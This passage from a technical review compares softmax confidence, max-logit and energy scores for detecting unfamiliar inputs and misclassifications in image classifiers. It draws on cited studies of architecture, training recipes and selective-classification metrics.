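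High confidence means a low D, which on its own would lower the energy scores of these unfamiliar frames and help energy reject them. But energy did even worse than the MSP, so the largest logits of these frames must often have been well above those of familiar frames. The MSP had an advantage here because it discards the size of the logits, which was misleading.

#### A two-class example

The OASIS-3 classifier has only two classes, which makes it possible to identify the source of the difference between the scores. Let m be the average of an image's two logits, and let a be half the gap between them. The logits are then m + a and m − a, and the scores are

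MSP = 1 / [1 + exp(−2a)]

MaxLogit = m + a

Energy score = m + log[exp(a) + exp(−a)]

All three scores increase with *a*, so if *m* were the same for every image, they would rank the images identically and have the same AUROC. The nine-point gap on far-OOD data must therefore come entirely from differences in *m*, the part of the logits that the classification loss doesn't constrain.

The training settings make such differences plausible. Gutbrod and colleagues gave the network a new final layer and trained it using Adam with a weight decay of only 0.000001. These settings don't force the mean logit to stay nearly constant. Subtracting each image's mean logit before computing energy would have raised energy's AUROC to the MSP's 78.5%.

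#### Small test sets

These medical results are reported to two decimal places but are less precise than that. Each task had only one trained network, and the ID test sets were small, with 251 cell images, 427 video frames and 181 brain scans. Sampling only 251 ID images gives an AUROC near 50% a standard error of about 1.8 points, even with unlimited OOD images. Energy's near-OOD gain on MIDOG was only 0.95 points.

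The error in a difference between two scores is usually smaller, because both use the same images. Energy beat the MSP on all seven near-OOD datasets for MIDOG, but these results aren't independent, because every comparison used the same 251 ID images from five microscope slides. All 427 ID frames for PhaKIR came from a single operation, so another patient's video could give quite different results.

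The paper's FPR95 figures also can't be compared directly with those in the original energy tests. Gutbrod and colleagues say the metric uses a threshold that accepts 95% of ID data. But the individual MIDOG results are all multiples of 1/251, the share that one ID test image represents. The calculation must therefore count wrongly rejected ID images, which is the reversed definition of FPR95.

### When energy and MaxLogit separate

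Energy and MaxLogit differed by less than two points on all three medical tasks, whose classifiers have two to seven classes. The gap was much larger in a small age-estimation experiment by Zhang and colleagues. The network estimates age from a photograph of a face by giving each age from 0 to 100 a softmax probability and taking the weighted average. The OOD images were of textures and places.

| OOD images | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy |
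|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 58.35% | 59.61% | 45.30% |
| Places | 39.73% | 41.47% | 63.65% |

MaxLogit stayed within two points of the MSP, while energy was 14 points below MaxLogit on textures and 22 points above it on places. Gaps this large are possible because a face can plausibly belong to someone of 34, 35 or 36, so the network can reasonably spread its probability over neighbouring ages. With 101 possible ages, D can be as large as 4.6 and can vary considerably between images. D evidently lowered the scores of faces relative to textures but raised them relative to places.

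## Why does the best score change with architecture and training?

The comparisons so far, mostly of ResNets, linked energy's advantage over the MSP to similar classes and high error rates. Neither explanation fits the results of Shijo and colleagues, who computed the three scores for six ImageNet classifiers with the same 1,000 classes, using the same six OOD datasets (iNaturalist, SUN, Places, Textures, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O). The first three classifiers in the table are convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image. The last three are transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare the patches with one another. Each score's cell gives AUROC, then FPR95, averaged over the OOD datasets.

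| Classifier | Accuracy | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 77.22% | 75.70% / 77.82% | 74.76% / 80.26% | 73.90% / 86.06% |
| MobileNetV3 | 77.90% | 77.64% / 74.95% | 83.17% / 66.39% | 83.61% / 64.33% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 84.77% | 81.87% / 56.76% | 79.06% / 55.93% | 75.96% / 63.70% |
| ViT | 88.17% | 85.85% / 45.21% | 83.21% / 39.92% | 81.38% / 40.86% |
| Swin | 85.27% | 83.68% / 54.19% | 83.56% / 47.94% | 82.18% / 48.67% |
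| Eva | 88.59% | 87.98% / 40.88% | 87.58% / 36.63% | 86.92% / 34.78% |

Energy beats the MSP on MobileNetV3 by 6.0 points of AUROC and 10.6 points of FPR95, but does worse than the MSP on both metrics with ResNet-50d and EfficientNetV2. ResNet-50d and MobileNetV3 have almost the same error rate, 22.8% and 22.1%, so the error rate can't explain why the MSP does better on the first and energy on the second.

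On all three transformers, energy has a better FPR95 than the MSP but a worse AUROC. On ViT, for example, energy accepts 4.4 percentage points fewer of the OOD images at the 95% threshold, but its AUROC is 4.5 points lower. Energy must therefore accept more OOD images than the MSP at stricter thresholds, as it did with the textures in the CIFAR-10 tests.

The ResNet-50d result is hard to reconcile with the claim by Liu and colleagues that softmax confidence is biased and unsuitable for OOD detection. The choice of datasets doesn't explain the result, since one of them, ImageNet-O, is biased against the MSP.

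Shijo and colleagues used pretrained networks from timm, a public model library, and don't state how each was trained. The six networks differ in design, in size (from 5.5 to 304 million parameters) and probably in training recipe, so the table can't separate the effect of architecture from that of training.

### Adding or subtracting the other logits

Shijo and colleagues explain the differences by the sign each score gives to the logits below the largest. Raising these logits increases the energy score but lowers the MSP. On this reading, ResNet-50d does best with a minus sign, MobileNetV3 with a plus sign and Swin with the largest logit alone, at least on FPR95.

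The explanation is incomplete, because log MSP is −D alone and doesn't contain M. A single formula makes the relationship clearer:

score = M + λD

Setting λ to 1 gives energy, and setting it to 0 gives MaxLogit. As λ becomes more negative, the ranking approaches that of the MSP. When λ is −1, the score is M − D, which is 9.53 for the earlier input A, with logits (10, 9.5, 0), and 6.00 for B, with logits (6, 0, 0), so A still ranks first. B ranks first, as it does under the MSP, only when λ is below about −8.5.

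Adding D helps MobileNetV3 only slightly. Moving from the MSP to MaxLogit raises its AUROC by 5.5 points, and moving on to energy adds another 0.4, so nearly all of the gain comes from keeping M. Adding D hurts EfficientNetV2 more than it helps MobileNetV3, as moving from MaxLogit to energy lowers EfficientNetV2's AUROC by 3.1 points and raises its FPR95 by 7.8.

Logits other than the largest separate datasets better in some networks than in others. Shijo and colleagues sorted each image's logits from largest to smallest and compared ImageNet with iNaturalist at each rank. In Eva, the second and 350th largest logits overlapped heavily between the two datasets, while the 190th and 900th separated them about as well as the largest did. In ResNet-50d, the 350th also separated them.

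A change in the spread of the logits could produce a pattern like Eva's. If the mean stays nearly constant, a wider spread raises the logits above the mean and lowers those below it, but barely moves those close to it. Logits ranked near the mean would then do little to separate the datasets, even though those ranked higher or lower do separate them. This is only a possible explanation, since the comparison doesn't measure the spread directly.

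### Choosing the signs for each network

Shijo and colleagues' detector, Adaptive Top-k Logits Integration (ATLI), selects which logit ranks to use and whether to add or subtract each one, using artificial OOD examples instead of real OOD images. Half of these examples are equal blends of two training images from different classes. The other half are feature vectors sampled from the low-probability outer region of a Gaussian fitted to the training features.

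ATLI sorts the logits of each training and artificial example and measures how well the logit at each rank separates the two groups, using AUROC minus FPR95. Besides the first rank, it keeps the 100 that separate them best. A rank gets a plus sign if its average logit is higher for training images and a minus sign if it is lower. To compute the final score, ATLI rescales the logit at each rank by that rank's mean and standard deviation on training images, then adds the average of the 100 signed logits to the largest logit.

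| Score | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 82.12% | 58.30% |
| MaxLogit | 81.89% | 54.51% |
| Energy | 80.66% | 56.40% |
| ATLI | 86.86% | 47.78% |

ATLI had a higher AUROC than all three simple scores on every network. Its advantage was smallest on MobileNetV3, where its AUROC was 0.5 points above energy's and its FPR95 was 1.1 points worse.

Choosing ranks separately for each network contributed little to the AUROC gain. A version that used the 10th to 80th largest logits on every network averaged 86.75% AUROC, but its FPR95 was 2.4 points worse. The comparison somewhat favours that version, because Shijo and colleagues chose the range after seeing which ranks worked well on real OOD datasets.

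They also tested the signs directly, using all 999 logits below the largest. ResNet-50d did better with all negative signs, and MobileNetV3 with all positive signs. Signs chosen from the artificial examples improved the results for all six networks. The useful sign therefore varies between networks, but these results don't show why. Nor do they apply directly to energy, because ATLI weights each selected rank equally, while energy gives much more weight to the larger logits.

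### Are the smallest logits noise?

The paper on GEN, a detector based on softmax probabilities, suggested that the smallest logits add noise to energy when a classifier has many classes. The rank comparison counts against this, since the 900th largest logit separated ImageNet from iNaturalist about as well as the largest did in both Eva and ResNet-50d.

Energy barely reflects that information because the smallest logits have so little influence on it. If the 900th class has a probability of 0.00001, raising its logit by 0.1 raises energy by only about 0.000001.

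After a large initial improvement, ATLI's performance also fell on almost every network as it used more logits. That isn't good evidence that the smallest logits are noisy, because ATLI adds ranks in order of how well they separate the artificial examples. The last ranks it adds are the ones that separate those examples least well, whether their logits are large or small.

GEN did better than energy on both metrics for five of the six networks, all but MobileNetV3. GEN's average AUROC was 85.33%, and it uses only the largest tenth of the probabilities. Softmax probabilities preserve the gaps between logits, since the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits. They don't preserve the logits' overall level, so GEN outperformed energy on these five networks without that information.

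### Transformers and neural collapse

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared a convolutional network, VGG-13, with a vision transformer on four ID datasets. They ranked the detectors and grouped those whose results did not differ significantly. On VGG-13, energy and MaxLogit were consistently in the leading group for the OOD datasets closest to the training data. Detectors based on distances and angles between features led on the more distant datasets. On the transformer, the most consistent leaders were GradNorm, which uses gradients, and a method that measures how well an image's features can be reconstructed from a compressed version.

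The difference in which score works best has been attributed to neural collapse, a pattern that can appear late in training. The features of images from the same class gather around that class's average, the class averages spread out at equal angles, and each class's weights in the last layer line up with its average. VGG-13 was close to this state on CIFAR-10, while the fine-tuned transformer was further from it on all four datasets.

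A ten-class example shows why the simple scores suit a collapsed network. Suppose every ID image has one logit of 9 and nine of −1. An OOD image whose features have the same length but point halfway between two classes would have two logits of 6 and eight of −1.5. Its energy score would be 6.70, compared with 9.00 for an ID image, and its MSP would be about 0.50 instead of almost 1. All three scores would detect it easily.

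Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained VGG-13 from scratch but fine-tuned a transformer pretrained on a large dataset. Because both the architecture and the training differed, their comparison doesn't establish that the transformer architecture caused the weaker collapse. Their rankings also don't determine whether energy outperforms the MSP on transformers, because both scores can fall outside the leading group.

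### One network trained in four ways

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) ran a more controlled test in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*. They trained the same architecture, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 in several ways and computed all three scores on the same six OOD datasets. The table gives the average AUROC over five runs.

| Training | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy | Energy minus MSP |
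|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 93.41% | 94.38% | 94.53% | +1.12 |
| ARPL+CS | 93.07% | 95.05% | 95.18% | +2.11 |
| Outlier Exposure | 98.57% | 98.58% | 98.57% | 0.00 |
| Mixup | 87.82% | 86.57% | 83.48% | −4.34 |

Changing only the training method widened, removed or reversed energy's lead, depending on the method. ARPL+CS, which learns reference points far from the features of the known classes, nearly doubled the lead.

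Outlier Exposure adds images from outside the known classes to the training set and teaches the network to give them the same probability for every class. This makes the three scores agree because, for a fixed mean logit, MSP, MaxLogit and the energy score are all lowest when the logits are equal. If the network learns to give OOD images equal logits, those images will rank lowest under all three scores.

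Outlier Exposure was less successful on larger datasets. In tests with a ResNet-50 and unfamiliar classes, Wang and colleagues found that MaxLogit's average AUROC fell from 84.05% with ordinary training to 80.81% or 71.12% with Outlier Exposure, depending on the source of the extra images. They suggest that the extra images in the CIFAR-10 tests happened to resemble the OOD test images, which is harder to arrange for ImageNet.

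#### What mixup changes

Mixup trains a network on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportions. An image that is 70% cat and 30% dog has a target probability of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. The network matches this target when the cat logit is only 0.85 above the dog logit and all the other logits are far lower.

With mixup, ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 95.45% to 95.81%, but energy's AUROC fell on all six OOD datasets, by between 3.9 points (LSUN) and 15.8 points (SVHN). Even when only SVHN, Textures and Places365 are counted, energy went from 0.8 points ahead of the MSP to 7.1 points behind it, so the reversal doesn't depend on the resized datasets with visible artefacts.

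Wang and colleagues suggest that mixup harms energy and MaxLogit by reducing the size of the largest logit. This can't be the whole explanation, since reducing every image's largest logit by the same proportion would leave MaxLogit's AUROC unchanged. Mixup must also have changed how the images rank by largest logit.

Mixup also widened the gap between energy and MaxLogit, which differ only by D. On SVHN, their AUROCs were only 0.15 points apart with ordinary training, but energy's was 8.0 points below MaxLogit's after mixup. The two scores must therefore have ordered at least 8% of the ID–OOD pairs differently after mixup. Mixup probably increased both D and its variation between images by making the network less confident. Energy always gives D the same weight, so D then had more influence on the ranking.

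A second set of tests complicates this account. Wang and colleagues trained networks on some of a dataset's classes and tested them on other classes, usually from the same dataset or a similar one. The table gives the average AUROC over four such tests.

| Training | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 88.90% | 90.32% | 90.34% |
| Mixup | 89.11% | 90.65% | 90.59% |

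Mixup slightly improved all three scores here, and energy stayed about 1.5 points ahead of the MSP. Wang and colleagues conclude that mixup worsens detection in both kinds of test, but these averages don't support that for unseen classes. Mixup worsened detection when the OOD images were house numbers, textures or scenes, which look very different from CIFAR-10's objects. These networks also had different sets of classes, so the appearance of the OOD images may not be the only reason for the difference.

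### Label smoothing

Label smoothing also softens one-hot labels. It takes a small share α of the target probability and divides it equally among all the classes. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the correct class has a target of 0.91 and each other class has a target of 0.01.

With ordinary labels, widening the gap between the correct logit and the others always lowers the loss, but with smoothed labels it does so only up to a limit. In this example, the loss is lowest when the correct logit is log(0.91/0.01), or 4.51, above each of the others. In the earlier measurements by Liang, Hou and colleagues, the largest logit of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 exceeded the mean of the rest by 9.1 on average.

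Label smoothing can make training lower the max logit, M. With ordinary labels, a gradient step on a correctly classified image always raises M. With smoothed labels, the correct logit changes in proportion to its target probability minus its current one, so M falls for training images whose correct class already has a probability above 0.91. OOD images aren't in the training set, so nothing in the loss directly lowers their M by the same amount.

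*Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that label smoothing made OOD detection worse at every strength tested, and that stronger smoothing did more harm. This happened even though smoothing can improve accuracy and make probabilities match accuracy more closely. The paper explains the harm by comparing smoothing with Outlier Exposure. Label smoothing combines the ordinary loss with a term that encourages equal probabilities for every class. Outlier Exposure applies that term to outliers, but label smoothing applies it to familiar images, so the network treats them more like outliers.

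Smoothed labels mathematically limit the gap, and detection declines in experiments. The limit plausibly explains the decline, but this is less certain, because limiting ID logits harms detection only if it makes more OOD images score higher than ID ones.

### Fifty-six versions of one ResNet

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) collected 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet in different ways, including ordinary training, data augmentation, adversarial training and newer recipes designed for high accuracy. They tested 21 detectors, including the MSP, MaxLogit and energy, on eight OOD datasets.

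They then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC came from each factor. The type of OOD data accounted for 34.2%, and the interaction between training and detector accounted for 21.1%, far more than training or detector did alone. An interaction means that a change in training helps some detectors and harms others, so no single ranking of detectors holds for every network. Without the near-OOD datasets, which were difficult for every detector, the interaction's share rose to 33.4%. These percentages cover all 21 detectors, so they don't measure how much the choice between energy and the MSP depends on training.

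Krumpl and colleagues also found that MixUp, CutMix (which pastes part of one image into another) and a newer recipe from the TorchVision library narrowed the distribution of maximum logits and increased the overlap between ID and OOD images. The increased overlap, unlike the narrowing alone, supports the idea that these recipes make M less informative, here on a much larger dataset than CIFAR-10.

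Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, lowered accuracy and reduced the margins between logits. Detection by the MSP improved steeply as accuracy rose from the level of these networks to the ordinary ResNet-50's 76.19%. Above that level, average performance across all detectors declined slightly, although the correlation with accuracy was only −0.08. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a modern network will detect OOD inputs.

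Zhang and colleagues found that several augmentation methods improved OOD detection, including one that uses mixup as a regulariser. The effect of mixup may therefore depend on how a training recipe uses it.

#### Detectors built for the standard network

Krumpl and colleagues found that several methods that modify a network's features before computing energy, such as ReAct, ASH and SCALE, did best or nearly best on the ordinary ResNet-50. They suggest that researchers in effect designed these methods around that network by developing and testing them on it.

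SCALE still had the best average rank across the 56 ResNet-50s. But when Shijo and colleagues tested it on six networks, its AUROC was below the plain MSP's on five, including EfficientNetV2, where it was only 58.33% against the MSP's 81.87%. A method can therefore work well across many training recipes for one architecture and still fail on another architecture. Krumpl and colleagues report that a preliminary test on vision transformers supported their main findings, but they didn't examine how training and detector interact there in the same detail.

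Results on ResNet-50 and its close variant ResNet-50d suggest how much training might matter when the architecture barely changes. Zhang and colleagues found that energy beat the MSP by 4.2 AUROC points on far-OOD images with ResNet-50. With ResNet-50d, energy scored 1.8 points lower than the MSP. The OOD datasets in the two comparisons overlap only partly, so some of the difference may come from the images.

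### Feature length and appearance

The size of a logit depends on the length and direction of the feature vector h, the list of numbers that the network passes to its last layer. Ignoring the small constant added to each class, the logit for class k is

z_k = |w_k| |h| cos θ_k

where w_k is the class's weight vector and θ_k is the angle between it and the features. Doubling the length of h doubles every logit, which has the same effect on the MSP as halving the temperature. For the logits 4, 2, 1 and 0, it raises the MSP from 0.831 to 0.979 and energy from 4.185 to 8.021.

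In the example, the MSP changes with feature length, although Wang and colleagues describe it as insensitive to length and energy and MaxLogit as sensitive. But the MSP can't rise above 1, while energy and MaxLogit keep growing in proportion to the length. An uninformative length should therefore harm energy and MaxLogit more than it harms the MSP.

Wang and colleagues projected features into two dimensions and found that the features tended to be longer for ID images. Training can remove the reason for this if the loss divides the logit vector by its length, because lengthening the features then doesn't reduce the loss. Detection may still improve or get worse, because training also changes the directions of the features.

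Another of their experiments suggests what affects logit size. They tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of known classes, and on easy and hard groups of unfamiliar ImageNet classes. The table gives AUROCs for separating each set from ordinary ImageNet images.

| Test images | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes in artistic styles | 80.53% | 86.71% | 87.04% |
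| Unfamiliar classes, easy | 80.16% | 80.28% | 79.76% |
| Unfamiliar classes, hard | 75.01% | 75.05% | 74.96% |

Energy's AUROC was 6.5 points higher than the MSP's when only the style changed, but slightly lower when the classes were new. Logit size therefore seems to respond more to unusual appearance than to an unfamiliar class. Paintings of known classes still count as ID, so energy's higher AUROC on them would mean more false alarms.

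Sensitivity to appearance could also explain why mixup harmed the energy score on house numbers and textures but not on unseen classes of similar objects. Mixup trains the network to assign strange-looking blended images to known classes, so an unusual appearance may reduce the logits less. Comparing feature lengths in the same ResNet-18 trained with and without mixup would test this explanation.

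## Which score suits a model that must also abstain from its own mistakes?

A deployed classifier should decline both unfamiliar inputs and familiar ones that it would get wrong. OOD benchmarks don't count failures to decline the second kind, because they treat every ID input as one to accept. If a detector rejects a painting of a familiar class, the benchmark counts a false alarm, even when the classifier would have mislabelled the painting and rejecting it was therefore right.

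Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that the stated purpose of most OOD detection papers is to catch a classifier's failures, but their experiments instead test whether a score can separate two datasets.

### Risk and coverage

*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) describes a selective classifier as an ordinary classifier plus a confidence score and a threshold. It gives its prediction if the score reaches the threshold and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of inputs it accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those inputs. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers risk. The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage, and the area under it (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. If the test set includes OOD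 inputs, accepting one always counts as an error.

Suppose a three-class classifier receives four inputs. It classifies G and H correctly, misclassifies the familiar input W, and has no class for the unfamiliar input U.

| Input | Logits | MaxLogit | Energy score | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G (correct) | 9, 0, 0 | 9 | 9.000 | 0.9998 |
| H (correct) | 7, 0, 0 | 7 | 7.002 | 0.998 |
| W (wrong) | 8, 7.8, 0 | 8 | 8.598 | 0.550 |
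| U (unfamiliar) | 4, 0, 0 | 4 | 4.036 | 0.965 |

Energy and MaxLogit both accept the inputs in the order G, W, H, U. The MSP accepts them in the order G, H, U, W.

| Inputs accepted | Coverage | Risk with energy or MaxLogit | Risk with the MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 100% | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average (AURC) | | 0.333 | 0.208 |

The MSP has the lower AURC, and it is the lowest that any ordering of these inputs could give. Energy and MaxLogit are better OOD detectors, though. Their AUROC is 100%, because all three familiar inputs score above U, while the MSP's is 67%, because it ranks W below U.

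*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that AURC doesn't meet the requirements for a good overall metric. It proposes a variant, AUGRC, which replaces the error rate among accepted inputs with the share of all inputs that the classifier both accepts and gets wrong, so early mistakes weigh less. At 50% coverage, accepting W gives a risk of one in four instead of one in two. In the example, AUGRC is 0.250 for energy and 0.188 for the MSP, which is the same order as under AURC but a smaller gap.

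### Why ambiguous inputs mislead energy

W's largest logit is high, so M is large. The second class has almost half the probability, so D is large too. MSP depends only on D and ranks W last. MaxLogit equals M, which gives W a score of 8, and energy adds D to that, for a score of 8.598.

If the softmax probabilities are accurate, a familiar input's chance of being misclassified is 1 − MSP, or 1 − exp(−D), which is 45% for W. This chance rises with D, and the energy score adds D to the largest logit. Among familiar inputs with the same largest logit, energy therefore gives the highest scores to those most likely to be misclassified.

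Cattelan and Silva cite Chow's rule, a classical result that the MSP is the best possible score for reducing the error rate when the probabilities are exactly right. The rule assumes that every input belongs to one of the classes, so the guarantee doesn't extend to OOD inputs. Energy may still be useful for finding mistakes, because correctly classified inputs also tend to have a larger M, which can outweigh the effect of D.

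### How well do the scores find mistakes?

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used both AURC and AUGRC in their comparison of VGG-13 with a vision transformer. On familiar test images, softmax-based scores such as the MSP and GEN did best on both networks. Their separate OOD test compared OOD images only with familiar images that the classifier got right. This keeps a score's handling of misclassified familiar images from affecting its OOD result, but it doesn't show which score is best when a model must reject both those images and OOD ones.

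Xia and Bouganis (2022) had earlier measured how much worse the energy score is at detecting a classifier's mistakes, in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*. They trained five ResNet-50s on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives the average AUROC for separating correctly classified images from each set of images that the classifier should reject.

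| Images to reject | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified familiar images | 90.41% | 82.05% |
| Unseen ImageNet classes similar to the known ones | 85.59% | 81.96% |
| iNaturalist | 94.23% | 94.13% |
| Textures | 92.88% | 95.37% |
| Microscope images of colorectal tissue | 94.86% | 99.07% |
| Average of all nine OOD sets | 91.00% | 92.06% |

Energy was more than eight points worse at finding mistakes, and it was similarly weak with a MobileNetV2 and a DenseNet-121. On iNaturalist, energy beat the MSP in an ordinary OOD test, which includes all the familiar images. That advantage disappeared when only correctly classified familiar images were counted, because it had come from giving higher scores to familiar images that the classifier got wrong.

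Jaeger and colleagues tested MaxLogit, but not energy, on a wider range of failures. With a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, the MSP did better than MaxLogit on ordinary test images (AURC multiplied by 1,000 was 70.2 against 87.6) and on corrupted ones (289 against 312). MaxLogit did better on unfamiliar classes from Tiny ImageNet (270 against 321), though they too left out mistakes on familiar classes when testing on new ones. The two scores tied on CAMELYON-17, a set of tissue images with only two classes. Algebraically, a tie is expected for two classes if the mean logit is the same for every image.

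#### A rounding error that harms the MSP

Jaeger and colleagues also measured how much 32-bit arithmetic harms the MSP by rounding very confident scores to exactly 1. On a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, rounding affected about 82% of the test images. It lowered the MSP's AUROC for finding mistakes from 94.9% to 85.9%, a larger drop than the gap between energy and the MSP in the ResNet-50 test. Comparisons on confident transformers may therefore understate how well the MSP finds mistakes unless the software avoids this rounding.

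They recommend 64-bit arithmetic or a temperature above 1. Another remedy is to compute D directly from the gaps between logits, using a function designed for the logarithm of numbers close to 1. This keeps the tiny differences without changing the ranking, whereas a temperature can change it.

#### Can another function of the logits do better?

Cattelan and Silva tested 84 ImageNet classifiers on detecting their own mistakes, using a rescaled AURC that is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. MaxLogit never improved on the MSP by more than 0.01. For VGG16, an older convolutional network, the MSP scored 0.184 and MaxLogit 0.338.

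But MaxLogit became the best score on average after a change to the logits. Their method subtracts the mean logit from every logit and then divides by the overall size of the result:

normalised MaxLogit = (M − mean logit) / (Σ |z_k − mean logit|^p)^(1/p)

The exponent p is chosen on held-out images, and a larger p gives the biggest deviations more influence on the measured size. With p = 2, the logits (4, 2, 1, 0) and (8, 4, 2, 0) both score 0.761. The method therefore discards the size of the logits, even though that size often helps to detect far-OOD inputs.

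Normalised MaxLogit made the biggest difference for EfficientNet-V2-XL, where the score fell from 0.440 with the MSP to 0.169. This classifier couldn't get its error rate down to 2% at any coverage with the MSP, but it could with normalised MaxLogit while accepting 55.3% of images. Of the 84 classifiers, 58 improved noticeably, and for the other 26 the MSP was already as good as any alternative tested.

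Cattelan and Silva link the improvable cases to underconfidence, which training with label smoothing or mixup may cause. This qualifies the finding that the MSP is the best score for detecting mistakes, but it doesn't support energy or plain MaxLogit. Their tests under changed conditions used corrupted or newly collected pictures of known classes, so they don't show how normalisation affects the detection of unfamiliar classes.

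### Counting both failures together

The best score for a combined test depends on the mixture of inputs. Xia and Bouganis varied the share of OOD images and the relative weight of the two errors. The MSP was best when misclassified images from the known classes dominated. Energy did better than the MSP when far-OOD images were common enough, but it was always worse when the OOD images were closer to the known classes.

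Their AUROCs allow a rough estimate of how common OOD inputs must be for energy to overtake the MSP. The AUROC for separating correct images from all others is the average of the AUROCs for mistakes and for OOD images, weighted by the number of each. The ResNet-50s misclassified 19% of familiar images. On the average OOD set, energy leads by 1.1 points on OOD images but trails by 8.4 points on mistakes, so it catches up with the MSP only when about 60% of all inputs are OOD. For the colorectal images, where energy's lead is larger, the figure is about 27%. For the similar ImageNet classes, energy never catches up, because the MSP is ahead on both mistakes and OOD images.

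*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tests all the failures together, using ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100 and DeiT-B, a vision transformer, trained on ImageNet. It calculates AURC on familiar and OOD images combined, with coverage measured as the share of familiar images accepted. The values are multiplied by 1,000. They depend on the number of OOD images, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

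| Test set | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 and near-OOD | **202.59** | 203.87 | 205.79 |
| CIFAR-100 and far-OOD | 368.07 | 346.30 | **345.83** |
| ImageNet and near-OOD | **241.44** | 303.42 | 355.94 |
| ImageNet and far-OOD | **98.15** | 157.43 | 214.35 |

Energy was clearly better than the MSP only on CIFAR-100 with far-OOD images, and MaxLogit achieved almost all of that gain. In the far-OOD test on ImageNet, energy did worse, with more than twice the MSP's AURC. Moving from the MSP to MaxLogit raised AURC by 59 points, and adding D to get energy raised it by another 57.

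The ImageNet result comes from one network, and its training may explain the result as much as the number of classes does. The standard DeiT training recipe includes mixup, CutMix and label smoothing, and the first two made the largest logit less informative in other experiments.

### Must one score do both jobs?

A defender of energy can reply that it was designed to find unfamiliar inputs, and that a second score can look for mistakes. The four-input example shows why this might work. Suppose that U's logits are (4, −4, −4) instead of (4, 0, 0). Its MSP is then 0.9993, higher than H's, and none of the three scores ranks both correct inputs first (each has an AURC of 0.333). But a rule that accepts an input only if its MSP is at least 0.9 and its energy score is at least 5 accepts exactly G and H, because the MSP threshold removes W and the energy threshold removes U.

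Combining the scores this way also removes most of energy's problem with ambiguous inputs. Energy and MaxLogit are nearly equal for inputs with an MSP of at least 0.9, so using one or the other as the second score makes little difference.

Li and colleagues tested rules of this kind, pairing the MSP with scores from various detectors. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000, computed from the lowest risk that any pair of thresholds achieves at each level of coverage.

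| Score added to the MSP | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 202.38 | 367.56 | 241.35 | 98.13 |
| MaxLogit | 197.76 | 343.24 | 240.66 | 98.10 |
| Energy | 197.99 | 342.04 | 240.78 | 97.78 |
| Distance to the nearest training images | 197.30 | 334.68 | 229.33 | 79.05 |

Adding energy helped on CIFAR-100 but made almost no difference on ImageNet. A distance measured in the network's features helped more in all four tests, especially on ImageNet. Such a distance can add information that neither M nor D contains.

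#### Combining two scores into one

Xia and Bouganis propose a smoother rule, called SIRC, which merges the MSP with a measure of familiarity s:

SIRC = −(1 − MSP) × (1 + exp[−b(s − a)])

The first factor is the classifier's doubt about its answer, and the second is a multiplier that grows as the input looks less familiar. The parameter a is three standard deviations below the average s of familiar images, and b is 1 divided by that standard deviation. For an image with average familiarity, the multiplier is 1.05, so the ranking stays close to the MSP's. It is 2 for an image three standard deviations below average and about 21 for one six below. An image with an MSP of 0.9 scores −0.105, −0.2 and −2.1 in these three cases.

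For s, they used the length of either the feature vector or the part of it that falls outside the directions typical of familiar images. With the second choice, SIRC raised the MSP's average OOD AUROC on the ResNet-50s from 91.00% to 92.56%, above energy's 92.06%. At detecting mistakes on familiar images, it scored less than 0.2 points below the MSP.

The later combined test only partly confirms SIRC's advantage. On CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues found that SIRC with feature length as s had a lower AURC than the MSP, 199.20 against 202.59 with near-OOD images and 354.96 against 368.07 with far-OOD images. Energy alone did better still on the far-OOD test. On ImageNet, SIRC was slightly worse than the MSP in both tests. Xia and Bouganis had used only convolutional networks, so their result may not carry over to DeiT-B.

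#### Choosing the thresholds

A rule with two thresholds can't do worse than either score alone if both thresholds are optimal for the test data, because setting one low enough switches it off. In practice, an operator has to choose them before seeing that data. Li and colleagues tested this case with the MSP and ReAct, the energy-based detector that modifies the network's features. They chose thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, then tested on MNIST. They measured F1, which balances the share of accepted inputs that the system classifies correctly against the share of familiar inputs that it accepts and classifies correctly.

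| Rule | Thresholds chosen beforehand | Best thresholds for the test data |
|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 24.4% | 27.2% |
| ReAct alone | 24.9% | 30.3% |
| Both | 26.0% | 31.9% |

The second threshold still helped, but only by 1.1 points over ReAct alone. Choosing the thresholds on a different kind of OOD image made the combined rule 5.9 points worse.
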